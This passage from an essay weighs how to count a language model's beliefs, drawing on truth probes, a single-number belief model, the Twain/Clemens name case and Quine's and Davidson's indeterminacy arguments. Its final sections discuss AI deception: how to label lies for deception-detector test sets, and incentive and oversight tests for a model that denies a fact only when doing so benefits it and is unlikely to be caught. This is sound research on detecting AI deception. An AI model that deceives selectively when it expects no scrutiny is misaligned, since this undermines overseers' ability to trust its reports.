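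A researcher could reasonably report the stable features as a partial inventory of a model's concepts, along with the settings and threshold she used, but this would not count any of the model's beliefs.

### One direction for truth or several

Truth probes seem closer to beliefs, since they apply to whole statements. If one direction in a model's activations marked every statement the model accepted, a researcher could use it to count the accepted statements in a list. The direction would have to work across subjects, which Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion also requires.

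The count depends partly on which layer the researcher probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated ones. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on the kind of statement they were trained on. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, they marked nearly all true negated statements as false and nearly all false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both kinds of statement well. A researcher who counted beliefs with a probe from layers four to ten would have recorded that the model believed nearly every false negated statement.

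*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that models have many directions for truth and no universal signal for it. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, most pairs of probes trained on different tasks pointed in different directions. A probe worked on another task only when its direction was similar to that of the probe trained on that task. Related tasks formed clusters.

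That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The paper treats directions as nearly orthogonal when their cosine similarity is below 0.5, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a similarity very close to zero, so 0.4 would be a substantial overlap. Two probes can also find different directions when the model has only one, if each picks up something else that correlates with truth in its own task. Still, the probes do fail to transfer, so a probe trained on one subject is not a reliable way to count a model's beliefs.

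Even if a model has several truth directions, perhaps one for geography and another for arithmetic, it doesn't follow that it has several beliefs about Paris. Truth directions are closer to attitudes than to contents, so counting them means counting the ways the model can accept something as true. A model with only one such direction could still have millions of beliefs.

### One number behind sixteen answers

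Smolin and Wilder instead count how many hidden quantities are needed to predict a model's answers. Their experiment used 500 cases in each of three domains. The first domain consisted of patients who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, a model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

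Each case had sixteen prompts. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rating on a five-step scale, and thirteen asked for a decision. One of the decision prompts was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve used three framings, with four versions of each. In the first framing, the model had to act if the probability was above a stated threshold. In the second it had to take a bet, and in the third it had to weigh a missed case against a false alarm.

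The versions matched. Consider a bet that wins $r$ points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is $z$, the bet is worth taking when

$$rz - (1-z) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad z > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

A model should make the same decision whether it is offered a bet that wins nine points, told to act when the probability is above 10%, or told that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

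Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all sixteen answers with one number per case, $z$, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed that

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with $\beta_j$ positive, so that a higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely. The number $\alpha_j$ sets how high $z$ must be before "yes" becomes the likelier answer, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply the model switches. If $\beta_j=1$ and the switch comes at 10%, a belief of 20% gives odds of $0.25 \times 9 = 2.25$, or a 69% chance of "yes". If $\beta_j=2$, the odds are $2.25^2$ and the chance is 84%.

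This restriction is essential because a single number can have as many digits as we like. Without it, $z$ could encode all sixteen answers in its digits, and any behaviour would fit.

The researchers estimated $z$ from the probability judgments alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable of their nine models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, $z$ explained about 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers being predicted. The predictions also worked well for a framing or domain that they had left out when fitting the formula. In the best models, the answer to the single question about probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

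They also gave each case a second number, since the answers might reflect two beliefs, or a belief and some other disposition. The predictions hardly changed across all nine models and all three domains. Replacing the straight-line formula with a more flexible curve made no detectable difference either.

In these cases, sixteen answers are good evidence of one belief-like state rather than sixteen. This is a claim about behaviour, since two internal representations that always agreed would produce the same results as one.

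The weaker models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. Such a model might put the probability of disease at 20% and turn down a bet that is worth taking above 10%. A single degree of belief can explain both responses if the model requires a higher probability before it bets, so the mismatch doesn't have to mean that the model has two conflicting beliefs.

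### What this leaves open about names

The same explanation could apply to Twain and Clemens. A model that affirms that Twain piloted steamboats but won't affirm that Clemens did may have the same degree of belief in both claims and a higher threshold for affirming the one with the less familiar name, or it may have a different degree of belief in each. We can't tell which from Smolin and Wilder's results, because all sixteen prompts about a case gave the same description of the patient, the player or the experiment.

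However, their method could be adapted. A researcher could take several hundred authors with pen names, ask the model eight questions about each author under one name and eight under the other, and fit the answers with one number per author and then with two. If one number fits as well as two once each name has its own threshold, she has no reason to count two beliefs. If the second number clearly improves the predictions, then for many of the authors the model has a separate state for each name.

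She should look at individual authors as well as the average. If the model has connected the two names for 95% of the authors, a second number would add very little overall, and she might report that the model has one belief per fact. That would be wrong for the other 5%, which may include the author she cares about.

### Whose beliefs they are

Counting beliefs also requires deciding which system holds them. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare language model. But he thinks it is misleading to say the model has beliefs, because it is completely passive until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. On this view, we could count what the weights store, but we shouldn't call it belief.

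If we treat each conversation as the owner of its beliefs, we can count repeated beliefs in two ways. A thousand conversations with our model, each with the same five beliefs about Twain, contain five thousand beliefs if we count every conversation's beliefs separately, but only five if we count each distinct belief once. The smaller figure is the useful one as long as the conversations agree.

A model's opinion of a case depends partly on the line of reasoning it has just followed. To test how much this affects prediction, Smolin and Wilder took twenty lines of reasoning per case from each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and put all sixteen prompts after each one. Answers predicted other answers better when both followed the same line of reasoning, sometimes by a lot, but they still had some predictive value across different lines. The weights seem to supply an opinion that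 each conversation then revises, so we need to count both the weights and the conversation as holders of opinions.

A persona is a third possible owner of beliefs. If a user asks our model to play a boyhood neighbour of Clemens in 1845, it should answer that it has never heard of Mark Twain, because Clemens hadn't yet taken the name. The neighbour may have two beliefs about Clemens and none under "Twain", while the model's weights still store three facts under "Twain". Personas seem to shift a model's internal representations of truth only part of the way, so a probe's output might fall between the neighbour's beliefs and the stored facts.

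A log entry in Lewis's format, which Chalmers adopts, begins with the subject. For the same model, an auditor could correctly record five beliefs for the weights, six for a conversation in which a user has just convinced the model that Clemens piloted steamboats, and two for the neighbour.

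## Whether there is a single right count

Suppose an auditor counts only the beliefs stored in the weights and ignores conversations and personas. She will still find that our model has three beliefs about Twain if she counts by referent and five if she counts by file. Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about whether one of these totals must be wrong.

### Realists, interpretationists and pluralists

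Realists think that a network divides into representations in one correct way, regardless of who studies it or why. Williams and colleagues find this assumption in the field's language, quoting one survey that describes the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features" and another that refers to "carving neural networks at their joints". A realist will see feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder breaks one feature into several, as a sign that nobody has found the right division yet.

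Realism fits well with representationalism, the view that believing something means having an internal state that has the right content and helps cause the system's behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat representationalism and interpretationism, which starts from behaviour, as the two most prominent traditions in theorizing about belief.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, attribute the view to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. In their example, a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model responds that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation in terms of weights and training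 data would be correct but too complicated to use. "The model believes that Lu is a French history professor" predicts most of the same answers in a few words. On this view, no particular neuron has to correspond to that belief. Lederman and Mahowald don't commit themselves to interpretationism, but they argue that if it is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs.

Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues think the right way to divide a network into parts depends on what researchers want to do with the division. Biologists, for example, study organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the one true level of description. The same point extends naturally to beliefs. Chalmers also calls himself an explanatory pluralist, but he means that an algorithmic explanation of a system and an explanation in terms of its beliefs can both be useful. Someone could agree with him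 and still think there is only one correct list of the system's beliefs.

### The indeterminacy argument

The main argument against a single correct list began with translation. In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language she doesn't know. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". She guesses it means "rabbit" and tests this by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations. People say yes when a rabbit is there and no when the animal is an owl, which supports her guess. But whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, so the same tests equally support translating "Gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part".

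The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine replied that she would first have to translate "is the same as", which might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* names Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor among those who developed this objection further. Many philosophers still find Quine's reply unconvincing.

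In practice, linguists choose "rabbit". Quine thought they follow a maxim, quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), that a short expression probably refers to an enduring object that moves as a whole. He denied that any objective fact supports the choice of "rabbit". Researchers who label a feature "rabbit" instead of "rabbit part" rely on much the same maxim.

Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, including physics, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation has a further problem, because rival translations remain possible even after we have settled on a theory of nature and, with it, all the physical facts. If he is right, nothing is left that could make one of those translations correct.

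Davidson extended the argument to belief. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either reading, as long as the interpreter used it consistently.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses this argument against Chalmers's thought log. Its reasoning goes roughly as follows.

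1. A system's beliefs are whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour and internal organisation attributes to it.
2. Several interpretations can fit all of that evidence, and meet every constraint on interpretation, equally well.
3. Some of them attribute incompatible beliefs.
4. By the first premise, there is no further fact that could make one of them the right one.
5. So there may be no unique sequence of beliefs to record, and what a log contains will depend on choices that its makers have already made.

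According to the abstract, we must either reject interpretationism or find stricter constraints. The second premise needs the most support, and examples about rabbits don't establish it for language models.

### How much of the count is at stake

Some indeterminacy about what beliefs are about makes no difference to how many there are. Davidson pointed out that we could take "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, provided that we also take "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Every sentence stays true or false as before. In general, let $f$ be any one-to-one mapping of things to things. If we reassign each name from $a$ to $f(a)$ and each predicate from the set $F$ to the set $f(F)$, then

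$$a \in F \iff f(a) \in f(F)$$

Davidson considered this as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. For counting, the comparison is a good one, because two objects with the same temperature on one scale have the same temperature on the other. Likewise, $f$ assigns one new referent to "Twain" and "Clemens", since they name one man, and a different one to the name of his brother Orion. An auditor who counts by referent therefore gets the same total whichever mapping she uses. (Rabbit parts are a harder case, because one rabbit has many of them.)

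Interpreters can disagree about how many people a model's answers concern. Suppose the model denies that Clemens piloted steamboats. One interpreter takes "Clemens" to refer to the writer, so the model is wrong about him. Another takes it to refer to an obscure man of the same name, so the model may be right. On the first interpretation the model's answers concern one man, and on the second they concern two. If the history of a name helps to fix its referent, the training text will usually support the first interpretation, but it may not settle the matter when it mixes several people who share a name.

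The auditor's totals of three and five come from different counting rules, so they are not rival interpretations of this kind. Someone who reports three and someone who reports five can agree on every fact about the network. A realist who says that one total must be wrong would have to show that only one of these rules counts beliefs.

### What could narrow the choice

Quine's linguist had only behaviour as evidence. Chalmers contrasts Davidson, who limited the interpreter to behaviour, with David Lewis, who allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about a person. Researchers studying a language model can use its weights and activations as well as its outputs.

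This extra evidence can decide between some interpretations. Friedman and Duede note that probes of the Othello network give very different results depending on whether researchers classify squares by colour or by which player they belong to. Suppose a black disc stays on e4 for several moves. A state that represents the disc's colour should stay the same, while a state that represents whether it belongs to the player about to move should reverse each time the turn changes. The network could output the same moves either way, but researchers could use its activations to distinguish the two.

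Structure won't settle every case. Chalmers concedes that theories that determine a state's content by how a system uses it "often leave many indeterminacies", and notes that philosophers increasingly combine use with the information that the state carries. Researchers also have to limit how they match a hypothesis to a network, or they can make almost any algorithm fit.

A second reply appeals to rationality. Lewis proposed six constraints on interpretation, including that a person's beliefs and desires should give him reasons for what he does, and that he should be willing to assert only what he thinks very probably true. If radically different interpretations could meet all six, Lewis thought, we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He later added that words tend to refer to the more natural candidates. For example, "green" refers to green things, not to things that are green until a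 certain date and blue afterwards. This may rule out rabbit parts, but it doesn't help us choose between counting by referent and counting by file, since Twain is equally natural under either name.

Interpreting language models by assuming they are rational is also risky. A researcher who always prefers the consistent interpretation can explain away any contradiction by adding a file. If a model answers first that Paris is in France and then that it is in Italy, she can say that it has two files labelled "Paris". To justify the second file, she would have to show that it helps to predict other answers. Researchers building a lie detector also can't rely on Lewis's constraint about assertion, because they would be assuming that the model is honest.

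Intervention is the most useful constraint on the count. The probes of the Othello network were wrong about only 1.7% of squares, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe could have computed the board from a list of moves in the activations. The experiments that changed the network's representation of the board are strong evidence against that possibility. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether a model has one record or two of a fact that it accepts under both "Twain" and "Clemens", though current editing tools are often too crude for this.

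Some interpretations will make the same predictions about every answer and every intervention. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give an example. Someone arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. Does he believe it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket? They doubt that there is always a deeper truth about such questions, but they don't conclude that beliefs are meaningless.

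Together these replies weaken the argument's second premise but do not refute it. Some entries in a log may still have several acceptable wordings, but researchers do not yet have good evidence that two radically different logs could both fit everything they can measure in a language model.

### Counts that fail

Even if the right count depends on our purpose, not every count is acceptable. A biologist can count one whale, or the whale's many cells, but would be wrong to count two whales. Once we have chosen what to count, the facts determine the answer, and some choices are useless.

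Lederman and Mahowald describe three standards that interpretationists can use to judge an explanation, and the same standards work for counts. An explanation should make accurate predictions, make them in a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use but predicts nothing, since we have no independent way of telling when the apple wants to fall.

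Our model accepts three facts about Twain and all but the steamboats about Clemens. Suppose an auditor asks about each fact under each name, which makes six questions, and compares three ways of listing the model's beliefs:

- One belief for each fact about the man predicts six yeses, and is right five times.
- One belief for each fact in each file, with the steamboats missing from the Clemens file, is right all six times.
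- One belief for each exact prompt is also right all six times, but predicts nothing about a seventh prompt with new wording.

The last list fits the answers only because the auditor wrote it after seeing them. Smolin and Wilder's results also count against such lists, since a single number for each case predicted answers to held-out prompts.

The test for mental files can distinguish between the other two lists. If a new fact taught under "Clemens" doesn't carry over to "Twain", the list with one belief per fact has failed again. If the fact does carry over, that counts against the list with separate files, unless the auditor can show that the model has linked the two files.

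Counting features does worse, because the larger total from a larger autoencoder needn't improve a single prediction about the model's answers.

Sometimes the best count is zero. Lederman and Mahowald allow that a model with beliefs can be somewhat inconsistent, because people also make speech errors and have false memories. But if a model contradicted itself on every question, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs. An auditor could still list its answers, but the list wouldn't help predict what the model would do next.

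### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Even among the rules that pass these tests, different ones suit different jobs:

| Purpose | What to sort by | What to record in the Twain case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an answer | File, or inferential role if the files are unclear | The model accepts the steamboats under "Twain" only | Each name needs its own tests |
| Checking truth | Referent and property | One fact about one man, right under one name and wrong under the other | Doesn't explain the error |
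| Editing a fact | The part of the network behind the answers | Whether a change under one name alters the answer under the other | The tool may cause damage that looks like a second record |
| Comparing two models | Referent and property, then which names each model connects | Both accept the fact about the man, but only one does so under both names | Activations in different models don't match up directly |

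A researcher can reach the wrong conclusion if she uses a counting rule that doesn't suit her task. If she edits a fact stored under the name "Twain" and counts beliefs by referent, she may report that the model no longer has a false or dangerous belief when it still has it under another name. If she compares two models by file alone, she may miss that their beliefs about the man agree.

### A denial that may not be a lie

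Suppose our model tells a user that Samuel Clemens never piloted steamboats. If we sort beliefs by referent, it has denied something it believes, but if we sort them by file, it may lack the belief that he did.

In the standard view summarised by Williams and colleagues, lying is making a false statement that one doesn't believe, and deceiving is intentionally causing someone else to have a false belief. If the model's Clemens file includes the claim that he never worked on a river, its denial is an honest mistake. If the file contains nothing about his work, the model has asserted something it doesn't believe, which fits the definition of lying but looks more like a guess. Smith and colleagues consider a narrower target for detectors, limited to cases where a model believes one thing and says the opposite, which excludes the guess.

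Sorting by file is better for this purpose. A model that has never connected the names Twain and Clemens can't use what it knows about Twain to tell that its denial about Clemens is false, so it can't be trying to hide the truth. If it has connected them, it may be lying even if it keeps separate files.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a deception detector. Each example needs a reliable label, honest or deceptive, and the label depends on what the model believes and wants. We can often work out an animal's beliefs from what it does because we can assume that it wants food and safety, but we are usually unsure of a language model's goals as well as its beliefs. A model that denies that Clemens was a pilot might want to inform the user, which suggests that it doesn't believe he was one, or to mislead the user, which suggests that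 it does. Both interpretations fit the answer, so this is a practical case of the indeterminacy problem.

They suggest that questioning a model is often enough to establish what it believes, if its answers stay consistent when researchers rephrase the question. But replacing "Twain" with "Clemens" only rephrases the question if we sort beliefs by referent; if we sort them by file, it asks a new one. A test set that used one name to establish a belief and the other to look for lies would label ignorance as deception. In RedirectQA, it would count a model's wrong answer under an alternative name as a lie whenever the model had answered correctly under the main name.

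These errors could lead researchers to choose the wrong detector. Suppose a test set contains 100 supposed lies, of which 60 are real and 40 are cases of ignorance. A detector that catches every real lie and never flags ignorance will appear to catch only 60% of the lies, while one that flags every mismatch between two names may appear to catch them all, even though it can't distinguish lying from ignorance.

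### What evidence would decide

Researchers can first test whether the model connects the two names when it has no reason to hide anything, by asking it who Samuel Clemens was and letting it reason in writing. If it never mentions Twain and shows little knowledge of Clemens, ignorance is the better explanation for the denial. If it readily answers that Clemens was Twain, ignorance is less likely, though the model may still have failed to recall the connection when it made the denial.

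Checking a model's beliefs in a new conversation can give misleading results, because the original prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself rather than made it lie. With the more fictional prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, telling the model to stop roleplaying was almost always enough to make it identify itself as Gemini again. Researchers should therefore keep the original conversation and change as little of it as possible.

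Researchers can then vary what the model has to gain. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. To find out whether it is trying to fool its owner, we would have to see how it reacts to signs that the owner doubts it. Similarly, researchers could give the model a reason to keep Clemens out of an exhibition and then remove that reason, or tell the model that the user will check its answer against an archive. If the model denies the fact only when the denial would help it and is unlikely to be discovered, deception is a better explanation than ignorance. Telling the model that Clemens was Twain would undermine the test, because that could stop an ignorant model's denials as well as a dishonest one's.

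Evidence from inside the network would also help. If the model is concealing the fact, it has to connect "Clemens" to its information about Twain to identify what to conceal. Researchers could look for that connection while the model is answering, then disable it. If the model still denies the fact just as often, the connection probably wasn't causing the denials. If the denials stop, or no longer depend on the model's incentives, the model was probably using the fact to determine what to hide.

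Failing to find an internal sign of deception would prove less than finding one. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program can regularly play a certain kind of attack without representing it anywhere, because each move comes from a separate search. Deception in a language model could likewise be a recurring pattern of behavior that the model doesn't represent internally. An interpretationist could still call it deception, but a probe trained to find a state shared by all lies would find nothing.

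When these tests disagree or can't be run, researchers building a test set should leave the example out. A detector trained on the label "lie" in such a case might learn only which names the model had failed to connect.
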